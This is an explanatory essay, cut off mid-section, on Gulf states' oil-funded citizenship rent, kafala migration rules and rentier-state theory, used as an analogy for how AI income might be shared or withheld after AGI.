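# Citizenship rent in the Gulf states as a model for sharing AI income after AGI

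## What is citizenship rent, and how do the Gulf states share it?

Citizenship rent is income, or benefits worth money, that a person receives because of their citizenship rather than their work or skill. The term comes from the economist Branko Milanovic, who uses it for the advantage of belonging to a rich country. It is unusually visible in Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Kuwait, Qatar, Oman and Bahrain, the six Gulf states that belong to the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC). Their governments collect large incomes from oil and gas and pass much of the money on to citizens. Foreign workers, who fill most jobs in private firms and households, have no claim to this money.

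Some writers on artificial intelligence have compared this arrangement with an economy after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all economically useful human work. In such an economy, a few firms or states might collect most of the income, and everyone else would depend on how they shared it. The strength of the comparison depends on the details of the Gulf system, including where the money comes from.

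### Rent and the rentier state

In economics, rent is income from owning or controlling something scarce, beyond what is needed to bring it into use. If a barrel of oil costs $10 to produce, including a normal return on the investment, and sells for $70, the other $60 is rent, which nobody had to work or take a risk to earn.

The Iranian economist Hossein Mahdavy introduced the idea of a rentier state in 1970, and Giacomo Luciani and others later applied it to the Gulf (Carnegie Endowment, 2008). The Egyptian economist Hazem Beblawi gave the definition that people still argue over. His *The Rentier State in the Arab World* (1987) sets four conditions: rents dominate the economy, they come from abroad, only a few people produce them while the majority distribute or spend them, and the government is their main recipient. The Arab oil states of his day fitted this definition closely. Oil employed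 2 to 3% of the labour force, made up 60 to 80% of measured output and supplied more than 90% of government revenue.

Beblawi emphasized that the money comes from abroad. A rent that one resident pays to another only moves income around within the country, so somebody at home must still produce it. A large rent from abroad can support a country even if its own producers are weak. Luciani similarly distinguished productive states from allocative states, whose main economic role is distributing money.

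Beblawi also concluded that citizens who pay almost no tax demand less say in government. This part of his theory has held up less well. Oil's share of Kuwaiti state revenue rose from 88.7% to 93.2% between 2003/4 and 2007/8. By the theory, this should have made the country more autocratic, but the Carnegie Endowment judged that Kuwait's politics contradicted that prediction.

### Two kinds of premium

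Milanovic came to citizenship from a different problem, global inequality. In *Is citizenship just a rent?* he imagines a French and a Malian worker with equal education, experience and diligence. The French worker earns at least five times as much because one works in a rich country and the other in a poor one. He writes that around 60% of lifetime income depends on country of citizenship.

His column for the economics site VoxEU explains how he makes such estimates. He took household surveys from 118 countries, conducted in or around 2008, and divided each country's population into 100 equal groups ranked by income. After adjusting incomes for local prices, he found that country alone accounted for more than two-thirds of the variation in income among the 11,800 groups. That figure describes differences between people across the world, not the share of any one person's pay that comes from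 their passport. The size of the premium also depends on how a rich country divides its income. Sweden's advantage over Congo is larger for the poorest tenth than on average, while Brazil's is smaller.

The method uses people's country of residence as a proxy for their country of citizenship. This works for most of the world, because 97% of people live in the country where they were born, but not for the Gulf, where large numbers of foreigners live alongside citizens on very different terms.

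Milanovic's rent combines a premium for living in a rich country with a premium for being a citizen of it. A Malian who gets permission to work in France collects much of the first without becoming French, and Milanovic notes that migrants from poor countries can double or triple their real incomes by moving. Similarly, a Nepali electrician in Doha probably earns more than he would in Nepal, but unlike his Qatari neighbour, he has no share in Qatar's gas revenue. The Gulf comparison concerns this second premium, between people who live in the same city. Noria Research's *Citizenship Rent and GCC Development Models* uses "citizenship rent" in this sense, to mean flows from state to citizen through entitlements, employment and access to subsidised goods, labour and business opportunities.

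### How oil income reaches citizens

The money goes first to the state, which hands out very little of it as unconditional cash. The state distributes more through government salaries than in any other way.

Beblawi wrote that every Gulf citizen could legitimately hope for a government job, and usually got one. This is still close to true in Kuwait. According to The Times Kuwait, the government employed 395,112 citizens at the end of 2025 and private firms employed 66,416, a ratio of about six to one. Kuwait has roughly 1.55 million citizens, so about one in four, including children, worked for the government. In mid-2026, Kuwaitis made up 14.2% of the workforce but 74.7% of government workers, according to Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet. Other oil exporters with very high rents per head average more than two citizens in public jobs for each one in private work. In most countries, the private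 sector employs four or five people for each public employee.

These jobs carry rent because they pay more than the same person could earn elsewhere. Noria Research reports that average public earnings in Oman are 97% higher than private ones. Some of that gap must reflect differences in education and seniority, so it overstates the rent, but the jobs also offer security and shorter hours. As a result, citizens have little reason to train for private work, and private employers have little reason to hire them.

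Gulf governments also share rent by selling petrol, electricity and gas at home for far less than they would fetch abroad, which saves households the difference. Much of this subsidy never appears in a budget as spending because the state forgoes export revenue instead. A family with a large air-conditioned villa and several cars gains more than a family in a small flat. Some of the benefit can also go to foreigners, who use the same power grid but are excluded from citizen-only salaries.

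The Gulf states also share rent through services. El-Katiri, Fattouh and Segal (2011), in *Anatomy of an oil-based welfare state*, list free health care, education and social security for Kuwaitis, and they credit the system with producing a relatively egalitarian economy. They also find that subsidised utilities and public jobs cause substantial distortions. Steffen Hertog, a political scientist who studies the Gulf economies, is more critical. In *Reforming wealth distribution in Kuwait* (2020), he calls cheap energy and mass public employment "quasi-welfare", generous in total but inefficiently and inequitably distributed. The two judgements are largely compatible, because a system can lift nearly all citizens far above poverty while giving some of them much more than others. Hertog has proposed replacing these channels with a basic income for citizens, and has studied the "outsider citizens"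 who never get a government job.

Housing and land are older ways of sharing the rent. In the early 1950s the ruler of Kuwait, Abdullah al-Salim, had the state buy land from notable families at prices that Beblawi describes as hardly related to market value. Qatar and the UAE copied the practice. Today's benefits include subsidised housing, land grants, import licences and state contracts, according to The Century Foundation, an American think tank. Far fewer people get the licences and contracts than use the free clinics.

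Citizens also collect money that never passes through the treasury. Gulf law long required foreign companies to sell through local agents and, in most states, to take local partners. It also reserved many trades for nationals. A citizen acting as a sponsor, or *kafil*, could therefore lend his name to a foreigner's business and take a share of the proceeds without doing anything else. These legal restrictions make his signature valuable. Beblawi thought this had turned citizenship into "a sort of financial asset", and his best evidence is from the Kuwaiti stock market boom. The government allotted each citizen shares in new companies, and those who did not want them sold the right to buy them, using their citizenship certificates as proof of entitlement.

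Noria Research estimates citizenship rent at 71% of Kuwait's budget in 2020/21, using public wages and subsidies as a rough proxy. This overcounts by including the pay of foreigners on the state payroll and of nurses and teachers whose work the country needs, and undercounts by leaving out sponsors' fees. Bahrain and Oman, which have less oil per person, spend a smaller share.

### Who is in the group, and how it stays closed

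The common description of Gulf citizens as a small minority fits some states much better than others. GLMM, a research programme on Gulf labour markets and migration, compiles the official counts, but Qatar and the UAE do not publish separate figures for citizens and foreigners. The best available figures for those two countries are the 2022 estimates reported in *National and Foreign Populations in GCC Countries* (De Bel-Air, 2025). GLMM notes that the data behind those estimates were no longer available by March 2026.

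| State | Citizens | Foreign nationals | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahrain | 46.6% | 53.4% | 2024 | GLMM |
| Kuwait | 32.1% | 67.9% | 2024 | GLMM |
| Oman | 56.8% | 43.2% | 2024 | GLMM |
| Qatar | 12% | 88% | 2022, estimate | De Bel-Air |
| Saudi Arabia | 55.6% | 44.4% | 2024 | GLMM |
| UAE | 13% | 87% | 2022, estimate | De Bel-Air |

Newer counts show similar citizen shares. Omanis were 56.8% of residents in August 2026, based on figures in Times of Oman's *Total population of Oman exceeds 5.3 million* (2026). Kuwaitis were 30% of residents in mid-2025, according to Gulf News' *Kuwait’s population tops 5 million, with expatriates accounting for 70%*. Citizens are the majority in Saudi Arabia and Oman, and the Saudi state has to spread its oil income over nearly 20 million citizens.

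Nationality law determines who shares in the rent. Gulf citizenship passes by descent, generally through the father, so a migrant's child born in Kuwait City is a foreigner, and so is the child of a Kuwaiti woman and her foreign husband. The Migration Policy Institute's *As the Gulf Region Seeks a Pivot* traces these strict rules to oil. Governments had to decide who would get a share of the oil income, and as immigration grew, they narrowed access to citizenship to protect its value.

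*Kafala*, the sponsorship system, governs everyone on the other side of that boundary. A migrant needs a local sponsor, usually the employer, who issues the contract and takes legal responsibility for the worker. The migrant's right to live in the country depends on that contract. Under the traditional rules, a worker who wanted to change jobs also needed the old employer's written consent, a "no-objection" certificate, and sponsors commonly held workers' passports. This dependence leaves workers little room to bargain over pay. Saudi men in 2012 earned on average two to seven times as much as foreign men in the same occupational category. Long residence also earns no right to stay, so a man can work in Dubai for three decades and have to leave when his last contract ends.

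Several states have loosened these rules. Bahrain, the UAE and Qatar dropped the no-objection certificate, and Saudi Arabia made it easier for workers to leave and re-enter the country in 2021. The Migration Policy Institute finds that most of the six states still keep essential parts of the system, and that the reforms have helped domestic workers, farm workers and other low-wage workers the least.

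### Why import workers and refuse them citizenship?

Suppose a state collects $60 billion a year in rent and divides it equally among 1.5 million citizens. Each citizen gets $40,000 a year.

Now suppose the state naturalises 100,000 people. The same $60 billion is divided among 1.6 million citizens, so each existing citizen's share falls by $2,500 a year, to $37,500.

Suppose the state instead admits those 100,000 as workers without citizenship. Each produces $30,000 a year and earns $12,000, which leaves $18,000. The total is $1.8 billion a year. If citizens divide it equally, each gets another $1,200, which raises each citizen's share to $41,200.

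Adding new citizens would lower the average share even if they worked for the migrant's wage on top of their share, so that the extra $1.8 billion still went into the pot. The pot would then be $61.8 billion for 1.6 million people, or $38,625 each, down from $40,000. A new citizen raises the average share only by adding more than that share to the pot. In this state that means adding more than $40,000 a year, and each worker adds $18,000.

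The condition helps explain whom the Gulf states let in. The UAE changed its citizenship law in 2021 to admit investors, professionals and people with special talents, but only if rulers' courts or senior officials nominate them. Saudi Arabia sells permanent residence for 800,000 riyals (about $213,000). This is an even better deal for existing citizens, because buyers pay the state without gaining a claim on its oil income.

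Gulf states can also restrict citizenship, which leaves fewer people to share the rent. A Kuwaiti decree of December 2024 made it possible to revoke citizenship that women had acquired through marriage since 1987. More than 32,000 women have faced reviews, and 2,500 lost their citizenship in January 2025 alone. Oman also made naturalisation harder in 2025. Noria Research interprets such measures as a way to make the rent last longer by reducing the number of claimants.

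The example is greatly simplified. Employers and sponsors keep most of the gain from cheap labour, so a citizen without a business may see little of the $1,200, and migrant competition may have pushed private wages below what he would accept. Rulers also had motives other than money. In the 1950s and 1960s, many of the Gulf's migrants were Arabs, and they brought strikes and pan-Arab politics with them. The Century Foundation describes how rulers turned in the 1970s to South and Southeast Asian workers, who were cheaper and easier to control. The example also assumes that rulers share with citizens, and why they do so is a separate question.

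### Is the Gulf still rentier?

In a 2024 paper published by Harvard's Belfer Center, the Emirati academic Abdulkhaleq Abdulla argued that the Gulf economies have become "post-oil and post-rentier". He pointed to the shrinking role of oil, new taxes, and the region's sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds), which include four of the largest in the world. *A Theory of Everything for the Middle East Political Economy* (Daoud, 2026) rejects all of this. Ziad Daoud, Bloomberg's chief emerging markets economist, wrote it at the Belfer Center in 2024.

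Daoud measures dependence on oil by the price per barrel at which a country can pay for its imports and for the money that migrants send home. This break-even price rose from $47 in 2016 to $64 in 2024 for the Gulf as a whole, but fell in Qatar, Oman and Bahrain. It is an imperfect measure of dependence, because a country that imports machinery to build new industries will push its own break-even price up. In Saudi Arabia, oil activity fell by 24.7% in the second quarter of 2026 from a year earlier and took total output down by 4.8%, while non-oil activity grew by 0.6%, Arab News' *Saudi non-oil activities up 0.6% in Q2* (2026) reports. The fall in total output shows that the Saudi economy still depends on oil, but a wholly dependent economy would have done worse outside the oil sector, at least if the slump lasted.

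Daoud is more convincing on tax. Gulf taxes raise less than 5% of GDP, against about 25% in advanced economies and over 15% in emerging markets. Governments have also presented them as a way to charge foreigners for the benefit of citizens, and taxes of that sort add to citizenship rent. The Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said that the money foreigners had been gaining would go into services and "even salaries", and Kuwait was planning in 2024 to raise petrol prices for expatriates only.

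The funds' dividends meet Beblawi's definition as well as oil revenue does, because they come from abroad, need few workers at home and go to the government. If the crown prince achieved his stated aim of making investments the source of state revenue, Saudi Arabia would no longer depend on oil but would still be a rentier state.

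## Who would be the citizens and who the migrants in an AI economy?

The Gulf's division between citizens and migrants could carry over to an AI economy in two ways. In the first, machines take the migrants' place and every human is a citizen, so nearly everybody does well. In the second, the citizens are the people with a claim on AI income, because they own shares that pay it or belong to a state that can tax it, and everyone else, which is most of humanity, is shut out.

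### Machines as the migrants

Selma Khalil, then a student at Wellesley College, spent the summer of 2017 researching the skills that Kuwaitis lacked for private-sector jobs. In The Spoke's *Downsides to Universal Basic Income?* she wrote that Kuwait "resembles an automated society which runs on UBI". A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no work or means test. Kuwaitis do not get one, but Khalil argued that the average citizen has a government job he is unlikely to lose and lives well regardless of how he works.

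Bryn Barnard, an artist who taught at a school in Kuwait for five years, quotes her in *Kuwait*, a 2026 essay for the Institute of Current World Affairs (ICWA). He calls the migrants "the human equivalent of robots" and treats the country as a small trial of a world without work. Sami Mahroum (2019) had already expected actual machines to replace the Gulf's foreign workers. He thought this could strengthen the bargain between Gulf states and their citizens, because those states already own the main industries and hand out the surplus.

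In *AI economy terminates as petrostate?*, the blogger Philip Greenspun (2026) applies the comparison to the United States. If AI and robots produced all of GDP, he argues, Americans would be like Kuwaitis, whose own efforts matter little compared with the oil. The government could nationalize the most successful AI companies and use the money to house and feed everyone.

Kuwait is useful evidence of how people live when their income hardly depends on their work, but much weaker evidence that everyone would share in AI income. Most of Kuwait's residents are foreigners, and this version of the comparison replaces them with machines that need no income. Kuwaitis share the oil money because one government collects it and keeps a list of citizens. No government collects money for all of humanity, so at best each country's citizens would share whatever AI income their own state could collect.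 Greenspun himself says that a country living off something like an oil well should not want immigrants.

### People without AI as the migrants

AI rents are the income above cost that goes to whoever owns or controls advanced AI or the chips, energy or sites it uses. The Intelligence Curse, an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, names the likely recipients: AI labs, the states where they are based, and the companies that supply chips, robots and electricity.

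Few people would have a claim on AI income as owners. Milanovic calculates in *How to prevent an increase in income inequality due to new technologies* that 77% of people in advanced and middle-income economies live in households with almost no cash income from capital ($100 a year per person or less). In the United States the figure is almost 60%. Most people would therefore depend on a state that taxes AI firms or owns part of them, and only a claim through the state is a citizenship rent. An American without shares who gets a federal payment funded by Nvidia's taxes collects a citizenship rent, while a man in Dhaka who owns Nvidia shares collects ordinary investment income.

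Anton Leicht, in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* (2026), counts 193 countries that have no frontier AI developer to tax or regulate. He thinks Americans have less to fear from AI than they suppose, because they can vote for a government that taxes the labs, restricts automation or even takes the companies over. A voter in Portugal or Kenya has no such power over a company in San Francisco. Leicht expects these countries to keep growing at about today's pace rather than become destitute, but the AI states would grow faster, and the other countries would have little say in what those states did.

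Matthew Yglesias is more worried about the poorest countries. In The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* (2026), he points out that almost every country that grew rich after Britain started with textiles, an industry in which cheap labour is an advantage. If robots make socks for less than the lowest-paid worker can, poor countries can no longer grow rich that way. He also expects rich countries to lose their main economic reason for admitting immigrants.

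| In the Gulf | With machines as the migrants | With people as the migrants |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens | All humans, or everyone in one country | Owners of AI, and citizens of states that can tax it |
| Migrants | AI systems and robots | Everyone else |
| Oil rent | The output of the machines | AI rents |
| The state that owns the oil | A government that owns or taxes the machines | The few governments with AI firms in reach |

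This model combines ideas from several sources. Khalil and Barnard contribute the Gulf comparison, while Yglesias and Leicht contribute the idea of excluded countries but do not use Gulf migrants as their example. The model also borrows from Milanovic and Hertog's work on citizenship and Gulf distribution, which neither appears to have applied to AGI. On AI, Milanovic proposes spreading the ownership of capital, taxing it more and giving governments stakes in new technology, but does not mention citizenship rent. In *The future of migrant work in the GCC*, written around 2019, Hertog considers how ordinary automation will change migration and expects fewer, more skilled migrants.

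### Oil belongs to the state, and AI does not

Gulf states receive oil income directly, whereas AI income goes first to private companies, and a government has to tax them or buy shares in them to get some of it. AI companies can also book their profits in another country, while an oilfield can't be moved. Data centres and power stations are harder to move, but the country that hosts them may collect little more than payments for land and electricity.

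Aran Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, has modelled how productive AI would have to be before a government could fund a large transfer from AI rents. Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, uses a payment of $12,000 a year to every American adult as his yardstick. It would cost about $3.1 trillion, or 11% of US GDP. He assumes that machines can do 42% of tasks, that no new kinds of work appear, and that the remaining human work stays important because machine output cannot easily replace it. With his US figures, the condition comes to roughly this:

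required productivity = [transfer ÷ (public share × (1 − cost share) × 0.14)]^0.66

Productivity here means how much better AI does the automatable tasks than earlier machines did. The transfer is a fraction of GDP, and the 0.14 combines the share of automatable tasks with the size of the capital stock and the general level of technology. Nayebi sets the public share of AI income at 14.5%, based on the effective US corporate tax rate, and the cost share at 60%, based on an estimate of OpenAI's margins. The bracket is then about 13.5, and the required productivity is 5.6 times the level before AI. If the public share rises to a third, the requirement falls to 3.2 times. Full public ownership would lower it to about 1.6 times if costs stayed the same, which Nayebi doubts.

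He presents this as a stress test, not a forecast, but the result for today's tax rate is impossible. A government that takes 14.5% of the 40% left after costs gets 5.8% of AI income. For that to equal 11% of GDP, AI income before costs would have to be 1.9 times GDP, and a country's capital income cannot exceed its GDP. Even if costs fell to 20%, AI income would have to be about 95% of GDP. With a public share of one third and costs at 60%, it would have to be a little over 80%, which is possible only if AI does most of the economy's work. If half of the taxable profit then escaped abroad, the required AI income would again exceed GDP.

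So a state that wanted to pay its citizens out of AI rents on this scale would need a claim on AI much closer to a Gulf government's claim on oil. States have acquired such claims before. Greenspun gives the example of Venezuela, which nationalized oil in 1976 and again in 2007. Nayebi points to Singapore and Abu Dhabi, whose governments collect investment returns as well as taxes. Gulf rulers are already acquiring stakes in AI. According to Digital Watch's *Gulf states reframe AI as the ‘new oil’ in post‑petroleum push*, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns the AI company Humain, and the UAE is funding a $100 billion AI investment vehicle called MGX.

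The Gulf comparison also fits countries that export AI better than AI economies in general, because oil rent comes from foreigners. When an American firm pays an American AI company to replace its accountants, part of the AI company's profit is money that used to be American wages. The country gains only what the AI adds or saves. If the government shares out the profit, part of what it distributes is the pay the accountants lost.

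### Gulf migrants are excluded but paid

Gulf migrants get no share of the oil money, but they earn wages because the economy cannot run without them. In some Gulf states, foreigners fill up to 99% of private-sector jobs, according to KAS, a German political foundation.

In *A Radical Solution to Global Income Inequality* (The New Republic, 2014), the legal scholar Eric Posner and the economist E. Glen Weyl argued that Gulf migration reduces global inequality despite the wide income gap between migrants and citizens. Migrants in the UAE lived on roughly $5,000 a year, against about $300,000 for Emiratis, a gap they thought wider than in apartheid South Africa. But these workers would have made around $1,000 at home in Bangladesh or India, and they sent more than three-quarters of their pay back. Weyl calculated that Qatar's migration did almost three times as much per person to reduce global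 inequality as ending all inequality within the United States.

Weyl (2018) makes the case more formally in *The Openness‐equality Trade‐off in Global Redistribution*. He finds that global inequality would fall more if the rich countries of the OECD copied Gulf migration policy than if they made all incomes within the OECD equal. This is because an extra $4,000 multiplies a Bangladeshi labourer's income by five but raises the income of a poor American on $12,000 by only a third. The comparison with Qatar is per person, and Qatar is too small to change the world total much. The comparison also measures only income, so it leaves out what a worker loses when his employer holds his passport.

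Posner and Weyl accept that the arrangement denies migrants rights, and they think this makes citizens willing to admit so many. Milanovic took a milder form of the same position in his 2016 book *Global Inequality*, suggesting that rich countries might admit more people if they gave them fewer rights than citizens. He does connect the Gulf with the value of citizenship there, but his subject is migration.

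The philosopher Christopher Bertram (2019), in *The Openness-Rights Trade-off in Labour Migration, Claims to Membership, and Justice*, objects with a story about a man in a castle. A lost hiker will freeze unless he lets her in, and he knows he can bring himself to open the door only if he may abuse her afterwards. She agrees because she would otherwise die. Bertram argues that the man cannot justify the abuse by saying he would not otherwise have saved her, since his unwillingness is his own fault. Voters who would admit migrants only on unequal terms are in the same position, because they could admit them with full rights and choose not to. He also doubts that limiting migrants' rights would make voters more willing to admit them. If voters dislike immigrants because they compete for wages, an immigrant with fewer rights is a more threatening competitor.

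Bertram's objection seems right as an answer to voters who want to excuse themselves, but it does not show that migrants would be better off if the Gulf states stopped admitting them. Both sides also assume that the rich country wants the migrant's work.

### What happens when a machine is cheaper

The invented example is a state with 1.5 million citizens and 100,000 migrants. Each migrant produced $30,000 a year but earned only $12,000, which raised the average citizen's share to $41,200.

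Suppose a machine does the same $30,000 of work for $5,000 a year. That leaves $25,000 for the citizens, or $2.5 billion across 100,000 jobs, and the average share rises to about $41,667. Citizens gain $467 each by replacing the migrants with machines. Each migrant loses a $12,000 wage and, under *kafala*, the right to stay.

Suppose he could earn $2,400 at home, the same one-to-five ratio that Posner and Weyl give. He might keep his job for a while by offering to work for $4,500, less than the machine costs but more than he would earn at home. Hertog describes how automation elsewhere could similarly push down wages, increase the supply of workers willing to go to the Gulf and so delay automation there. But once the machine costs less than $2,400, the migrant cannot compete at any wage worth travelling for.

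The cost of the machine also determines whether citizens could afford to compensate a migrant it replaces. At $5,000, citizens save $7,000 on each job, which would not cover the $9,600 lost by a migrant who goes home. At $1,000, they save $11,000, enough to cover his loss with $1,400 left over, but the Gulf arrangement gives him no claim to that saving.

Machines cheap enough to replace migrant workers do not yet exist for most of the Gulf's manual work. Hertog noted that wages were only 32% of non-government, non-oil output in the UAE in 2012, against 60% or more in most economies, so employers there had less to gain from automation. But foreign workers are rarely unionized and could do little to resist it. QCAI (2020), a Qatari AI research centre, estimated that existing technology could automate work equal to 670,064 foreigners' jobs and 49,764 Qataris' jobs. It concluded that Qatar was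 unlikely to face the feared trade-off between growth and inequality, because most of its workers are expatriates who turn over quickly. This holds for inequality within Qatar only because foreign workers who lose their jobs go home and are no longer counted.

The loss then falls on another country. Rafia Zakaria's Dawn column *AI and the UAE* (2025) warns that Pakistan depends on the money its workers send home from the Gulf, and that Pakistani families plan their children's education around Gulf jobs. In 2020 the UAE and Saudi Arabia were the world's second- and third-largest sources of remittances, according to the development think tank CGD.

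The largest gap in the comparison is that Gulf migrants earn a wage, while a person whose labour nobody wants does not. That person is worse placed than the migrant, and more like someone who hoped to work in the Gulf but never got a visa.

### Could outsiders still share the gains?

Yglesias remains pessimistic, but he acknowledges that the machine that replaces a Nepali worker in Doha could also work in Nepal. Poor countries needed foreign customers to earn the money for capital and know-how, and AI could make much of that know-how nearly free. A country with cheap AI doctors, teachers and engineers might build industries for its own people without first selling clothes to Americans. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, are also concerned, because they expect AI to reduce the need for both labour and raw materials,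 which many poor countries sell.

If many firms compete to sell similar AI, buyers everywhere get most of the benefit and there is little rent to share. If a few firms control the best systems, the rent is large and foreigners pay it. Leicht thinks access to these systems may narrow. When Anthropic gave a first group of organizations its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, the group included no firm or government outside the United States. He advises countries to offer sites, electricity or money for data centres in return for guaranteed access, and to hold on to things that AI developers need, as the Netherlands does with chipmaking machines and South Korea with memory chips. A country that manages this has a small source of rent, as the Gulf states have in oil, but most poor countries have nothing comparable to offer.

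The other reply is to pay people directly, wherever they live. Anna Yelizarova is a founding researcher of the Windfall Trust, which works on how to share AI wealth. In *The Missing Institution*, she proposes a global dividend, a regular payment to individuals that would begin with the poorest communities. The money might come from shares in AI companies, taxes that governments pass on to an international fund, or fees on firms that automate much of their workforce. An older proposal, the Windfall Clause, would have AI labs promise to give away part of their profits above a threshold such as 1% of world GDP. Yelizarova thinks this is too weak because companies can stay under the threshold by shifting or reinvesting profits.

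Her precedents show that such payments work, but only inside a closed group. Alaska pays each resident between $1,000 and $2,000 in a typical year out of its oil fund. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians pays its members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue, and tribal law protects the payments. In 2021 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a public fund that would hold shares in companies, but even that would have paid only American citizens.

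A fund that received 1% of world GDP each year could pay everyone on Earth roughly $140. That would be a real help to someone living on $1,000, but it is a small fraction of the $4,000 they would gain by moving to the Gulf. Larger payments would require rich countries to be much more generous than they have been so far. Brookings' *Migration as a Way to Reduce Global Inequality* reports Weyl's estimate that the transfers that would do the most good are about $30,000 per American, while actual aid was about $100.

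## Why would rulers share with people whose work they do not need?

Gulf rulers could keep far more of the oil money than they do. Citizens do little of the work that produces it and pay almost no tax, so a ruler who closed their schools and clinics would lose hardly any revenue. Writers on oil states have drawn opposite conclusions from this, and predictions about states that might live on AI income are split the same way.

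### Neglect or generosity

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine predict that rulers will neglect people whose work they do not need. They think governments look after people because people produce taxable income and can remove a government by voting or rebelling. A state that taxes wages recovers some of what it spends on schools and roads. Once AI does the work, the state can fund itself by taxing AI companies, and it no longer recovers what it spends on schooling. Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse. The name comes from the resource curse, the claim that resource wealth tends to worsen a country's growth, government or welfare. They also expect competition to discourage generosity, because a state that taxed its AI firms to fund a basic income might fall behind one that did not.

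Their main example of the resource curse is the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It has more than $24 trillion of untapped minerals, yet an estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. This is a poor example, because unmined minerals yield no rent and the country has a long history of war.

Rentier-state theory, which Beblawi and Luciani developed largely from Arab cases, predicts that a ruler with oil money will buy the population's acquiescence with broad welfare benefits, a strategy called mass co-optation. Eibl and Hertog (2023) point out in *From Rents to Welfare* that the theory never explained in any detail why a ruler would choose to spend the money this way. Formal models of oil-state politics instead predict neglect, and they do explain why. In these models, rulers gain little from a healthy and educated workforce, and they worry that educated people will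 organize against them.

Most statistical studies have linked resource income to worse health and schooling. But many compare countries with the same GDP per head, and oil raises GDP directly. They therefore compare an oil state with a country that grew equally rich through industry, when the useful comparison would be with the same state without its oil. *The Resource Curse Exorcised* (Smith, 2013) instead followed countries through major resource discoveries since 1950. Incomes and education rose, infant mortality fell, and democratic institutions got worse. That is roughly what happened in the Gulf, although such an average can hide large differences in how generous individual states were.

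### Are most Saudis and Omanis poor?

Some writing on AI goes further and mistakenly treats it as a fact that Gulf states neglect their citizens. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI companies use to measure and bill the use of their models. They cite Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman to show what happens when a state stops needing its people's work, and write that most citizens of these countries live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman.

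*Poverty in the GCC countries* (2023), a report from the United Nations commission for Western Asia (ESCWA), provides the most direct evidence. It estimates that 13.6% of Saudi nationals and 10.1% of Omani nationals were poor in 2021. The rate was 7.5% in Bahrain and below 2% in Kuwait, Qatar and the UAE. Gulf statistical offices have proposed no poverty lines, so the commission had to construct its own. For a Saudi household, the line was about 5,400 riyals ($1,440) a month, which is well above destitution.

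Oman does not look destitute on other measures either. Its statistics office counts nobody living on less than $1.25 a day and records 11 deaths of children under five per 1,000 births, the Oman Observer reports. The World Bank's *Macro Poverty Outlook* (2026) puts life expectancy at 80 years. The UN's 2025 human development ranking, which combines health, education and income, placed Saudi Arabia 37th in the world and Oman 50th, according to The Media Line's *Bahrain Ranks 3rd in the Arab Region in UN Human Development Report*.

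The claim is closer to the truth in Venezuela. A 2025 survey of 11,352 households found that 68.5% were in poverty and 31.7% were in extreme poverty, according to Crónica Uno's *Descenso en pobreza de ingresos no alivia la crisis*.

Not all Gulf citizens live well. In some Gulf states, the richest tenth of households spent 16 times as much as the poorest tenth, according to ESCWA's *3.3 million GCC nationals live in poverty* (2023). But Saudi poverty fell from 18.2% in 2010 to 13.6% in 2021. Anyone who cites the Gulf as a warning of mass destitution has to explain why its rulers share as much as they do.

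### Oman before and after 1970

The political scientists Eibl and Hertog begin with Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which fit opposite theories. Both countries had resource rents slightly above $8,000 per head between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat ruled each for decades afterwards. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from 263 to 109 over the same period, and the president's small entourage kept the oil money.

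These figures are not quite comparable. Infant mortality normally counts deaths before the age of one and child mortality counts deaths before the age of five, so if the labels are right, the real gap in 2010 was even wider. A bigger problem is that Equatorial Guinea's oil boom began only in the 1990s, whereas Oman had been exporting oil since the 1960s, so some of Oman's lead must come from its head start. Even so, Equatorial Guinea had received large rents for more than a decade by 2010, and its mortality was still above the sub-Saharan African average of 89.

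Oman's history is better evidence, because its policy changed abruptly while the oil kept flowing. Sultan Said bin Taimur ruled when the country found oil in the mid-1960s, and he behaved much as the formal models predict. His 1968 budget gave 75% to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education. He thought schooling would produce rebels, and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people".

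Sultan Said of Oman still faced rebellion. A leftist insurgency began in the southern region of Dhofar in 1965. It became openly Marxist in 1968 and aimed to take over all of Oman and its neighbours. By 1969, a second movement was recruiting discontented young Omanis in the cities. Its attacks on the army in 1970 convinced Said's son Qaboos and his British backers that the regime might fall, and they deposed Said that July.

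Qaboos ordered schools, clinics and water supplies within days. Total spending rose from 20.6 million rials to 46 million by 1971, and by another 70% in 1972. Oman had three schools in 1970 and 68 in 1973. Qaboos also kept paying for the war. In 1975, defence and security still took 45% of a budget that had grown to more than 500 million rials. By 1976 he had defeated the rebels in Dhofar and suppressed the networks in the cities.

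Eibl and Hertog reconstruct these decisions from British diplomatic records, including reports of Qaboos saying in private that Oman's stability depended on rapid development. They acknowledge that British advisers and a family quarrel make the case unusual. Said also faced an insurgency for five years without sharing anything, which complicates the case further. The rebellion did not change his mind, but it gave other people a reason to replace him.

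### Why a threatened ruler shares

Eibl and Hertog's theory starts from the same cynical assumption as the formal models, that rulers want to stay in power and, beyond that, to keep as much money as they can. They share it when a lasting, organized mass movement could take over the central government. Rulers can pay off rivals within the elite directly, which is much cheaper than building schools. Separatists usually want to govern themselves and are hard to win over with clinics, so rulers tend to fight them.

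A ruler could also try to crush a movement that wants to take power in the capital, but soldiers and police may defect or the conflict may escalate, and he could then lose everything. Welfare reduces support for the movement and leaves him in charge, which free elections might not. Oil revenue lets him pay for both soldiers and hospitals without taxing the people whose support he needs, while a ruler without oil has to choose between the two.

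### The test across countries

To see whether this holds outside Oman, Eibl and Hertog used a database in which experts rate opposition movements around the world. They counted a country as threatened from the first year in which a movement posed a substantial danger to the regime, and as oil-rich if it consistently received at least $500 per head in oil rents. The data start in 1950.

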